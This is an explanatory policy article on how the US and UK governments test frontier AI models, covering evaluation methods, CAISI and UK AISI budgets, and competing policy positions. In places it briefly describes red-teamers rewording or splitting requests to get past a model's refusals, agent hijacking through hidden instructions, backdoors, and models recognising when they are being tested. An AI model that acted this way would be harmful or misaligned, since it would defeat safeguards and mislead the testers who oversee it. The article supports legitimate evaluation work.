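# Government and AI safety evaluation: whether to fund and define the tests or slow development

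## What does it mean for a government to evaluate an AI system?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what people can make it do. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their own systems this way. Since 2023 governments have done it too, mostly with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems available. These models write text and code, answer questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. Governments care because the skills that let a model repair software or explain virology might also help someone break into a water system or grow a pathogen. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing before release could not rule out that the models would help novices develop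 biological weapons.

People often compare AI evaluation with car crash tests. The US road-safety agency runs cars into walls with dummies inside, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) contrasts this with the much looser arrangements for AI. The crash-test comparison is imperfect because a car has one main use and crashes in a limited number of ways, while a general-purpose model has no complete list of uses and may answer the same request differently when the wording changes.

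Testers have to ask several questions about the same model. To measure its hacking capability, they ask whether it can find a flaw in a program and exploit it. They also ask whether it would do so when nobody had asked, which they call propensity. If the developer has trained the model to refuse such requests, they test these safeguards by asking whether a determined user can get the help anyway. A model can do well on the safeguards test and still have alarming capabilities.

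### The main kinds of test

The cheapest test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, used results from 22 frontier models on this benchmark and two others to study how uncertain the scores are. The uncertainty can be large. If a model gets 160 of 200 questions right, it scores 80%, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points. Its true rate on questions of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 86%, so a rival that scored 83% may be no better.

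*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the steps for running a benchmark properly. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the EU. Testers first write down why they are testing and exactly which ability they want to measure. They then choose suitable tasks, fix the wording of the prompts and the settings of the model, and try a small batch to catch errors. Finally, they do the full run and log every input and output. A computer can mark multiple-choice answers immediately. For open-ended answers, experts write a marking scheme that a second language model often applies, so the guide advises testers to check a sample of that model's marks against human judgement.

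In red-teaming, experts act as adversaries. A professional hacker, for example, might spend hours trying to get a model to help with an attack. When the model refuses, the hacker rewords the request or splits it into steps that look harmless individually, and records which attempts succeed. Bengio and colleagues see the method's main advantage as the team's ability to adapt to the system being tested, which a fixed list of questions cannot do. The result depends on who is on the team and how many attempts they get.

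A red-team exercise usually ends when the model produces harmful text. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that this doesn't show whether a user could do anything with the text, or how much the same user could have achieved with an ordinary web search. An uplift study tries to find out by comparing people who use an AI system with people who have only the other resources open to them. Uplift is how much better the first group does at a task. If 30 of 100 novices finished a task with the model and 20 of 100 finished it with the internet alone, the uplift would be ten percentage points.

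*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a study of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned novices to use either language models or only the internet for five laboratory tasks that together resemble a standard genetics workflow. The work took place in a biosafety laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Such a study provides about the most direct evidence a tester can get on the question, but it is slow, and the paper, published in February 2026, covered models from the previous summer.

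The newest kind of test evaluates agents, models that use tools such as a web browser and decide for themselves what to do next. Testers give the agent a goal inside a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment built to resemble a real one, and watch how far it gets. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, runs simulated cyber-attacks that take many steps to complete. In spring 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of these simulations from start to end. Reviewing an agent's steps matters as much as scoring its result. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent tests, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight correctly but makes a serious mistake along the way, which only the record of its steps would show.

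No single method is enough, and the British institute combines them. Its approach, published when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, starts with broad, shallow automated tests, then has experts follow up on the results, and reserves uplift studies for a few key domains. All of these methods depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability through better prompts, tools, extra time or further training. With too little of that effort, a strong model can get the same results as a weak one. This is one reason UK AISI, which tested 16 models in its first year, insists that its results are not "government safety certificates" and never endorses a model as safe.

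### Six things a government can do

"Government testing" can mean at least six different activities, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

A government can pay for research. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025 has a heading "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem", and *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by the Georgetown research centre CSET, also lists a programme at the Pentagon's research agency to make models easier to understand and control. A government can also write test methods and standards. In January 2026, NIST announced a voluntary draft guide to benchmark testing in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

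A government can also run the tests itself. UK AISI does this in Britain, and CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, does it in the United States. The US government created the centre in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed it CAISI in June 2025, as MeriTalk reports in *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*; its official name has been CAISSI since autumn 2026. Governments often combine testing with research and standards. A House draft bill of June 2026, which FedScoop described in *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, would have CAISI write voluntary guidelines and evaluate models, and would set up shared testbeds alongside CAISI.

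A government can also leave the testing to others and oversee the organizations that do it. The Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), proposes that a federal body accredit third-party auditors, which are private firms separate from the developer that test a model or check the developer's safety practices. The same body would assign the auditors, so that a company could not choose its own.

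The remaining two activities involve compulsion. One is requiring tests. The EU's 2025 Code of Practice, written to help companies comply with the EU AI Act, lists evaluations among the duties of makers of the most advanced models, though no European official has to approve a release beforehand. The other is making release depend on the results. A rule that bars a model's release until a public authority permits it is called preclearance. The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, comes close to preclearance. As MeriTalk reports in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to certain models before release, and could generally release them only after acting on the agency's recommendations.

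Whether any of this slows AI down depends on the activity. Research grants, published methods, a government laboratory and an accreditation scheme need not delay a release, because the company still decides whether to take part and when to ship. But a company may choose to wait for a voluntary test to finish, and officials alarmed by a model may use some other power. In July 2026 Transformer pointed out, in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, that nobody has a legal duty to heed CAISI, yet the administration had by then put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

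A required test can delay a release, but only by the time it adds to work the company would have done anyway. If the official test takes 30 days and the company needs 20 of those days for its own final checks, the delay is ten days. If release depends on the result, the delay has no fixed limit and lasts until the developer fixes the problem or the authority changes its mind. Lawmakers can set a limit, as in the Gottheimer–Lawler bill, which gives the government 30 days and a possible 30 more, and lets the developer go ahead if the government misses its deadline.

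Blocking a model's release does not halt development. The company can keep training its next model while it waits, and it can use the blocked model in its own work unless the rule covers internal use. A rule about release therefore affects the pace of research only indirectly, through lost revenue and staff time.

### Four positions

Governments have to choose among these activities before the evidence is available. Acting early may lock in rules that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma," and there are four competing answers to it.

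Current US federal policy is to test AI systems without slowing their development. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up classified tests of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary scheme for early government access, and its section on frontier models states that nothing in it authorises compulsory licensing or preclearance. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has told Congress that CAISI could use more resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The best argument for this policy is that a government can learn from good tests which dangers are real and where to aim its defences, whereas slowing every developer gives up growth and security today to guard against dangers that nobody has yet measured.

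Others, including Gottheimer and the Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, want the government to test AI systems and block those that fail. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports the Leadership Now Project's call for a government power to halt the riskiest deployments. Supporters of this approach argue that finding out a model can help someone build a weapon protects nobody if the government cannot stop the model's release.

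A third camp would start with pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development, by agreement or by law. Its supporters can argue that models are improving faster than anyone's ability to test them, so the tests, and the defences that rely on them, need extra time to catch up. They can cite Bengio and colleagues, who found that reliable testing before release had become harder, partly because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

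The last position is that private bodies should do the testing. Its supporters argue that specialist firms can pay for scarce experts and work at the developers' speed, while a small public office on a fixed budget cannot guarantee either. Kratsios told Congress that it is hard to recruit testers who could earn far more in industry. Gottheimer replies that outside firms lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

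These positions overlap more than their supporters tend to admit. Who runs a test is a separate question from what happens when a model fails it, so a person could want both private auditors and a power to block releases, or both a slower pace and a bigger budget for CAISI. Much depends on whether the tests can reliably separate dangerous models from safe ones. If they can, a power to block releases looks attractive and a general slowdown looks wasteful. If they can't, a blocking rule will stop some harmless models and allow some dangerous ones, which strengthens the case for slowing development and also the case for keeping government out of release decisions altogether.

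### Timeline

- **2023:** Britain and the United States set up the first national AI safety institutes.
- **November 2023:** At the Bletchley Park summit in England, 28 countries sign a declaration on AI safety; 11 countries and the leading developers agree to collaborate on safety evaluations.
- **May 2024:** Second summit, in Seoul.
- **November 2024:** Governments found the international network of AI safety institutes.
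- **February 2025:** Third summit, in Paris.
- **June 2025:** The US institute becomes CAISI.
- **23 July 2025:** The White House publishes its AI Action Plan.
- **30 January 2026:** NIST releases its draft guide to benchmark testing.
- **2 June 2026:** President Trump signs Executive Order 14409.

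## What does US federal policy argue for?

The fullest statement of the US position is *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on 23 July 2025. Its three parts recommend actions for federal agencies on innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. At an event of the Milken Institute (2026), Kratsios described it as the administration's national strategy. The plan is not a law and has no funding of its own. The White House uses a yearly memo on priorities to steer agencies' research budgets towards the plan, but Congress decides how much money the agencies get.

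The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), as reproduced in the policy database AGORA, puts deregulation first. It calls early on for removing "red tape" and argues that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". Later in the same part, it includes testing among measures to help industry, mainly as a way to find out how well AI products work. It discusses the dangers that worry security officials, such as help with weapons, in the third part.

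### What the plan asks agencies to do

The passage headed "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem" has five recommendations, and none of them puts a duty on an AI company.

NIST, including CAISI, is to publish guidelines that help federal agencies run their own evaluations of AI systems and check whether the systems comply with existing law. An agency that wants a model to summarise medical records needs a different test from one that wants help with tax forms, and few agencies have staff who can design either.

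The White House assigned the underlying measurement science to NIST, the Energy Department, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and other science agencies. The Energy Department runs the national laboratories, and the NSF funds much of the research at American universities. Measurement science, or metrology, studies whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure, how much the result would vary if the test were repeated, and whether another laboratory would get the same result.

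CAISI is to bring federal agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to share what they have learned about building evaluations. The Energy Department and the NSF are to invest in testbeds, which are secure, realistic settings where researchers can try out AI systems before they go on the market. The plan mentions farming, transport and healthcare as possible areas. The Commerce Department is to convene the NIST AI Consortium, a group of outside organisations that works with NIST, to develop measurement techniques that many testers can share.

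The plan's third part has a section on national-security evaluations, which CAISI leads in partnership with the developers and with agencies that have expertise in cyberattacks or in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The reasoning is that American companies have the most capable models, so dangers in those models show what foreign adversaries will soon have. CAISI is also to work with national-security agencies and research institutions to keep the tests up to date. The plan calls for NIST, CAISI, the Energy Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to recruit leading AI researchers for this work.

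CAISI leads two kinds of test on Chinese models. The first, which comes from the plan's passage on free speech, looks for censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, and CAISI may publish the results. It measures political content, so a model could fail it without being dangerous in any other way. The second, which CAISI runs with national-security agencies, covers sabotage and influence. Testers look for backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to control a system) and other malicious behaviour in foreign AI that American businesses and infrastructure operators use.

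The evaluations passage also suggests that regulators should "over time" explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. A poor test result could then eventually count against an AI product that already needs a regulator's approval, such as a diagnostic tool. So the administration accepts tests with legal consequences where a law already covers the product, but it objects to a new system of rules for AI in general.

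### The argument in steps

The administration has never set out its reasoning as a single argument, but the pieces are in the plan and in officials' statements. Put together, they run roughly like this:

1. The country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and security benefits.
2. Burdensome regulation would cost the United States its lead.
3. Poor measurement slows the adoption of AI and hides security risks.
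4. Losing the lead would be worse than the harms that restraint could prevent.
5. So the government should measure AI systems and should not restrain their development.

The claims about standards, regulation and measurement are empirical, so evidence could prove them wrong. Whether losing the lead would be worse than the harms is largely a value judgement.

The administration's web page *AI Action Plan* links size to standards in almost the same words. The link is plausible, since foreign companies that build on American models and chips will tend to adopt American technical conventions too. But a country can also set rules without leading in AI. Kratsios told a House subcommittee in January 2026 that the administration was defending American companies from "foreign nations' stifling regulatory regimes", according to the record Lima-Strong (2026) published in *Transcript*. If those regimes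 can constrain American companies, a large market gives a government some power over standards even when the leading developers are elsewhere.

Kratsios has offered two arguments for the claim that regulation causes the United States to lose its lead in AI. In September 2025 he told senators that the country had a comfortable lead in 2020 and that the gap had begun to close significantly by 2024 (Hendrix, 2025, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Michael Kratsios Testifies*). This comparison doesn't show that regulation was the cause. The Action Plan says President Biden's AI order "foreshadowed" an onerous regime, so the heavy federal rules it warns about were mostly still to come when the gap narrowed. At the January hearing, Kratsios also cited the EU AI Act, which he called a mistake because a single set of rules for every use of AI leads to less innovation.

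The argument also depends on what counts as "burdensome". Almost everyone would oppose rules that add cost without adding safety, but people disagree about which rules those are. A 30-day test of the few most capable models may differ greatly in both cost and safety benefit from a licence for every AI product.

The plan describes large organisations as slow to adopt AI for reasons including distrust, complicated regulation and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. Kratsios told the House subcommittee that people using a medical model, for example, should be comfortable that somebody has tested it. Better tests would plausibly help reduce distrust, but they would do little for a hospital whose main obstacle is regulation.

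The claim that poor measurement hides security risks has more support. At an event on the plan in July 2025, Kratsios said that how to test models properly was "still an open scientific question" (Zhang, 2025, *Trump Plan Highlights AI for Science*). He described the state of the art as a biologist asking a model questions and seeing what comes back, and doubted that anyone could scale this up or standardise it across countries. CAISI researchers Keller, Steed and Bergman take a similar view in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, which describes part of the centre's job as finding the open questions in AI measurement and making progress on them.

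If nobody yet knows how to measure these models well, that is a good reason to fund measurement. But it complicates the rest of the argument, because it also makes a reassuring test result weak evidence that a model is safe. People who want to slow development also argue from the same premise.

The value judgement has become more explicit since the plan came out. In October 2026 Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. He argued that coming second would increase the risks from adversaries, including risks nobody has identified yet, and that being first would make the country better able to deal with them. Part of this argument is a prediction that evidence could bear on. The rest depends on how someone weighs a loss of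 national power against, say, a small chance of an engineered epidemic, and people could disagree about that even if they agreed on every forecast.

Someone could accept all four premises without fully accepting the conclusion. The premises support a presumption against broad restraint, but they are compatible with a narrow power to stop a particular model once testers have found it dangerous. The administration has not treated its own conclusion as absolute either. In June 2026 it restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models on security grounds.

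Kratsios usually argues that existing regulators should handle AI in their own fields. At the January hearing, he cited the Food and Drug Administration for medical diagnostics and the Federal Aviation Administration for drones. This works well for a product with a definite use, but it is much less clear which regulator would be responsible for a general-purpose model that helps someone break into a power company's network.

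### Who should run the tests?

Officials also differ in emphasis on how much testing the government should do itself. The day after the plan came out, Kratsios complained that the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST and turned it into an agency for evaluating model safety. He wanted NIST to go "back to basics" on standards and measurement, after which companies could "do all the evals that they ever imagined", as quoted in FedScoop's *Kratsios*. In January he told the House subcommittee of an "unfortunate overemphasis" on evaluating a handful of frontier models. He expects most businesses to use smaller models that are fine-tuned for a task, or trained further on specialised data. He thinks NIST would help most by working out how a bank or a hospital can test such a model.

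Yet the plan published the previous day had put CAISI in charge of testing frontier models for national-security risks. The two views are compatible if companies check ordinary quality while the government tests for weapons and hacking, where testers may need classified knowledge. But writing standards and testing for these risks require the same small staff, so a month spent on a standard for hospital chatbots takes an expert away from looking for dangerous capabilities in a new frontier model.

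### What agencies had done by August 2026

The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked the plan's 103 recommendations against public evidence as of 27 August 2026. It found 7 completed and 54 partly implemented, together about 59% of the total, and another 9 in progress. It could not verify the remaining 33 from public sources, and some of that work may be secret.

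"Completed" is also a fairly weak standard. It means that the administration had produced a public administrative output, such as a document or a programme, whether or not it changed anything. Although the review is favourable to the plan, it concludes that the record is strongest where a department can meet a recommendation by issuing paperwork. There is much less evidence of results that depend on construction, new money or agreement with outside parties.

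The federal government had made more progress on evaluation than in many other areas. By the cutoff, CAISI had published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It had also published a preliminary assessment, conducted jointly with UK AISI, of the cyber capabilities of a third, Kimi K3. The Wilson Center review takes this as evidence of a working evaluation function, but it found no public record of how agencies use the findings when they buy AI or protect infrastructure. The NSF had also funded testbeds in fields including farming, transport, disaster response and wireless systems.

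On 27 March 2026, in slides for its outside advisory committee, NIST (2026) counted more than 25 actions in the plan that name it directly and matched its projects to them. Some of the matches are close. For example, under the item on guidelines for agencies, NIST listed its draft guide to benchmark testing, which was open for public comment until the end of March, and publications on the statistics of evaluation and on monitoring AI systems after release.

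Other matches are looser. The slides include, under measurement science, experiments on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. CAISI had published those in January 2025, six months before the plan. NIST listed a series of public webinars as its match for the twice-yearly meetings on building evaluations. Its Information Technology Laboratory, which is separate from CAISI, runs the webinars, and more than 1,700 people registered for the one in March. A webinar that large can spread information, but it is a poor substitute for a meeting where agencies compare tests that failed. A "re-envisioned" AI Consortium was still to come.

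By the policy's first anniversary, its measurement work had produced documents, evaluations and testbeds, but there was little sign yet of what agencies did with them. The administration moved more forcefully against regulation. In December 2025 an executive order set up a process to identify state AI laws to challenge and tied that review to federal grants. In January 2026 the Justice Department created a task force to sue states.

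The December order went further than many readers of the plan had expected. The plan had told the federal government not to interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws". *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) had praised that passage as a wise retreat from a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate had voted down 99 to 1. Kratsios defended the order at the January hearing, arguing that only large companies can afford to comply with 50 sets of rules. He said the national law the administration wanted would not override lawful state rules on child safety. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, called the order unconstitutional.

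### The budget objection

Early reactions to the evaluation proposals were often favorable. Bullock, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, listed the national-security tests first among the plan's strengths and called the recommendations on evaluation promising for a science "still in its infancy". He warned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. But Lofgren told the House subcommittee that the plan "only minimally" addressed the risks of AI.

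The most damaging criticism was that the plan relied on the NSF for measurement science and testbeds while the administration was proposing heavy cuts to the NSF's budget. Zhang reported that the budget request would add money for AI in many of the foundation's research directorates while cutting those directorates' overall budgets by 40% to 75%. At the Senate hearing in September 2025, Tammy Baldwin, a Democrat from Wisconsin, said the administration had already cancelled more than $800 million in NSF grants. She argued that praise for American AI meant nothing if the government was "cutting the legs out from under our researchers".

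Representative Haley Stevens said at the January hearing that the 2026 budget proposal would cut NIST's funding by $325 million and eliminate 500 jobs in its laboratory programme. Her fellow Democrat Suhas Subramanyam said that NIST had fired more than 400 employees and that the NSF had lost over a third of its staff.

Kratsios replied that AI was the one area where the administration had kept its proposed funding steady while it tried to "right size" the rest of the budget. He said he was not familiar with the NIST firings, and that any organisation should review whether it has the right team for its goals. The NSF has continued to spend on AI. In July 2025 it announced $100 million for five AI research institutes, and it has since announced a $400 million network of automated laboratories, $380 million of it from NSF funds.

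This answers the narrow charge that the administration was underfunding AI research, but not the charge about evaluation, because testing an AI model takes more than AI research. Kratsios's own example of the state of the art was a biologist questioning a model, and a testbed for farming needs people who understand farms. If the foundation protects its AI grants by cutting biology and the social sciences, it may lose some of the people who know what a good test in those fields would look like.

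Congressional appropriators voted in early January 2026 to increase NIST's funding, according to IAPP's *How OSTP's Kratsios views future of US AI legislation, NIST's role*. The vote weakens the objection's prediction about NIST's budget, though extra money does not immediately bring back experienced staff. The White House had asked for a cut, so NIST, the agency at the centre of the plan, owes its increase to Congress.

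### The Super Intelligence Force

After the June 2026 executive order on frontier models, Trump signed another on 29 September. It tells executive agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official communications and other non-statutory documents, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI*. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. The order applies the term to AI in general, so "SI" in a federal document need not refer to such a system. In the same week, leading AI companies agreed at the White House to a voluntary accord that includes internal controls and external audits.

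On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Clayton. Clayton, a corporate lawyer by training, chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, in Trump's first term. The other leading members are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and is to consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and infrastructure operators, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

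According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, the group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government's role should be. Counting from the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027. The group does not appear to have published any findings yet.

Officials expect industry to remain the main manager of AI risk, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed by Hindustan Times. Under its charter, the task force will review how companies report hacks, breaches and other incidents to the government, and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing powers. A preclearance law would go well beyond that remit. Clayton told the Journal that he expected "mechanisms developed in dialogue", as in other industries. The White House can extend the task force's work past the deadline or hand its functions to a permanent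 agency.

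## Why should public money pay for AI tests?

Officials expect companies to remain the main managers of AI risk, so taxpayers could reasonably ask why they should pay to test those companies' products. The four main answers justify different kinds of spending.

One reason for public funding is that test methods are close to what economists call a public good, something that many people can use at once and that is hard to withhold from those who haven't paid. Suppose a sound test of hacking ability costs $2 million to develop and would be worth $300,000 to each of 20 companies, or $6 million in total. A company that paid for the test alone would lose $1.7 million, and the other 19 could copy the method once it was public, so each company has a reason to wait for another to pay. A company could keep its test secret, but then nobody outside could check its results or compare them with a rival's.

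UK AISI, for example, gives away Inspect, its software package for running evaluations. DSIT, Britain's science and technology department, calls Inspect an international reference point, though DSIT is the institute's parent and so isn't a neutral judge. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil-liberties group, made a similar case for NIST in its comments on the Action Plan, arguing that small businesses in particular benefit from outside expertise on how to assess AI tools.

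This argument supports research grants, testbeds, free software and published methods. It does not support paying for a routine test of one company's new model, because most of the benefit goes to that company. It also does not require a government laboratory, since a university could develop the methods just as well. An agency can publish how it builds a test, but it has to keep some of the questions private. Once questions are public, developers can train on them, deliberately or not, and a high score no longer means much.

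Another argument for public funding is that AI models can harm people who never bought them. If criminals use a model to shut down a town's water supply, most of the victims will not be customers of the company that made it. Suppose a $1 million test would prevent $5 million of expected damage, but the developer would bear only $500,000 of that damage through lawsuits and lost sales. The developer would lose money by running the test, even though the benefit to society far exceeds the cost.

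So companies left to themselves will probably test too little, but taxpayers don't necessarily have to pay for the rest. A government could require the tests, make developers liable for damage or charge them a fee, much as governments do with polluters. The Federation of American Scientists proposes funding its accredited auditors with a fee that companies opt into. The case for public money is stronger when the government can't charge the developer. For example, CAISI could hardly charge DeepSeek for evaluating its models.

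Buyers also have trouble judging safety claims. A hospital can try two models on its own paperwork, but it has no good way to find out which is more likely to help an intruder steal patient records. If buyers can't recognise the safer product, they won't pay more for it, and a company that spends more on safety gets little in return. The Federation of American Scientists points out that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by the developer or by a firm the developer chose.

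The government is one of these buyers. Federal agencies reported 2,133 uses of AI in 2024, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology, which warned them about wasting tax money on "snake oil". Checking whether a tool works before an agency buys it is an ordinary cost of purchasing and hardly needs special justification. For other buyers, the argument supports public funding only for tests whose results are published and can be compared, but the Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

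Finally, some tests need knowledge that only governments have. To tell whether a model's advice about a weapon is dangerously accurate, a tester has to know the right answer, which may be classified. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) describes agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under which CAISI can test models in classified settings. Specialists from other agencies take part through a joint task force. Developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the underlying model can do.

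The best argument for a government running tests with its own staff is that some tests require classified knowledge of weapons. This argument has persuaded some people who are otherwise wary of AI safety policy. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, a newsletter essay from March 2025, called the Biden administration's idea of AI safety "hopelessly broad" but considered measuring catastrophic risks "obviously a government function". But the argument covers only a narrow set of tests. Checking whether a chatbot gives sensible advice about tax forms, for example, doesn't require a security clearance. The argument also conflicts with the public-good argument, because an agency can't publish a method that would reveal what it knows about weapons.

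### Objections

Outsiders find problems that developers have missed, even though developers know their own models best and can spend far more on testing than a small public office can. In July 2026 Transformer reported that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI but none found by CAISI. This suggests that a public tester can add something, but that having one is not enough. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil-rights nonprofit, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if the largest companies are also building their own evaluation teams and hiring outside firms. Except on weapons and hacking, an agency has to show what its tests add, and it has good reason not to repeat work that companies already do well.

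Pay is a more practical problem. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists a salary of $143,913 or $169,279, depending on grade, for both new AI evaluation scientists and senior specialists in offensive hacking. Kratsios told Congress that he wants an organisation that can recruit talented people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop. Some people have accepted the lower pay. Paul Christiano, who once ran a team at OpenAI, became the centre's head of AI safety in April 2024, according to Axios' *Biden administration taps top AI talent* (2024), and UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff. But a bigger budget would not necessarily make recruitment easier, because NIST's request would create 34 posts at roughly these salaries. CAISI would need many more people but could not offer them much more money.

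A public test could also entrench a poor measure. Companies that know which test the government uses have a reason to tune their models to it, and officials may write it into contracts that outlast its usefulness. The Center for Democracy & Technology notes that different ways of measuring qualities such as safety or fairness can lead to different conclusions about the same system. An agency can lower the risk by publishing several methods and giving each an expiry date. NIST's methods are voluntary, which also makes them easier to abandon. Private benchmarks can outlast their usefulness too, but people give a government's test more weight, so its flaws would probably do more damage.

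Money does least to answer the objection that companies or politicians might bend the agency to their own purposes. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, argues that CAISI, as "industry's primary point of contact" in government, has moved away from the old institute's work with academics and civil society. The Commerce Department also told CAISI to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation, an awkward assignment for a body that has to judge American companies' products.

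Public funding could also expose the tests to political pressure. NIST's request includes $5 million for research and published evaluations "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values", a phrase that a later administration could interpret very differently. A duty to publish results and a budget fixed for several years would help CAISI resist such pressure. They might not be enough, because the Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies in general.

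### Comparing the budgets

According to the Associated Press, CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Official documents support these figures, but the two sums cover different things.

MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B 'Minibus' Funding Deal* describes CAISI's money for fiscal 2026 as part of $55 million for AI research at NIST. According to the wording quoted by Federal Budget IQ, NIST is to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI, of which "up to" $10 million is for CAISI. Congress therefore capped the testing centre's funding while setting a minimum for the wider programme. CAISI also received $10 million in each of the two previous years.

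In Britain, DSIT (2025) planned the institute's budget through 2029–30 at a level meant to maintain its current operations. The table converts pounds to dollars at an assumed rate of $1.33 per pound.

| Budget | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10m | The sum Congress provided |
| CAISI with its loan, fiscal 2026 | About $15m | The same sum plus half of a two-year, $10m loan from a federal technology fund |
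| CAISI, requested for fiscal 2027 | $27m | An $11m base plus $16m for new staff, tests and reports |
| All AI work at NIST, fiscal 2026 | At least $55m | CAISI and NIST's other AI research and measurement science |
| UK AISI, 2025–26 | £66m (about $88m) | Testing and research on making AI safer |
| UK AISI, each year from 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £60m (about $80m) | The same work at its current scale |

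The Associated Press's figure of one-eighth matches a comparison of $10 million for CAISI with £60 million for the British institute. Transformer reported that the British institute had "almost six times" CAISI's funding, which fits if it counted the loan and compared $15 million with £66 million. Both comparisons are sound, but neither uses exactly equivalent figures.

Some of UK AISI's budget pays for research on aligning and controlling AI systems rather than for tests. But AISI lists some of its resources separately, including priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. AISI shares these machines with others, so their value shouldn't be added to its yearly spending, but access to them may reduce how much computing time it has to buy. The £60 million may also leave out some overheads, because the department's core administrative costs, £368.8 million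 according to DSIT (2026), come from a different budget from its research.

The American figure leaves out even more. NIST spends at least $45 million on AI outside CAISI, and some of this pays for measurement science that Britain might do inside its institute. Counting all $55 million would make the British budget only about one and a half times the American one, but it would overstate American spending on comparable work. Much of NIST's other AI work has little to do with dangerous capabilities, and Britain has its own National Measurement System, with a separate budget of £131 million for 2026–27. For testing frontier models, the British budget is probably much closer to eight times the American one than to one and a half. UK AISI also has more than three times CAISI's staff, according to Transformer.

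The EU AI Office is harder to compare because it enforces the AI Act as well as evaluating models, so its total budget would overstate what it spends on tests.

The administration's fiscal 2027 request would narrow the gap by raising CAISI to $27 million. But the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a July hearing, shows that the same request would cut NIST as a whole by 54%, from $1.85 billion to $854 million. Much of the cut comes from ending a programme for small manufacturers and one-off projects that Congress had added, but general research on measurement would lose $52.9 million, more than three times what CAISI would gain. Measurement science for biotechnology would lose another $20.4 million. Basic research on measurement is a public good for the same reason that test methods are, so anyone who wants to fund AI tests on that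 ground should be uneasy about these cuts. Congress may not agree to them. On 12 November 2026, six weeks into the fiscal year, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) still had only a draft of its spending bill.

### What $10 million buys

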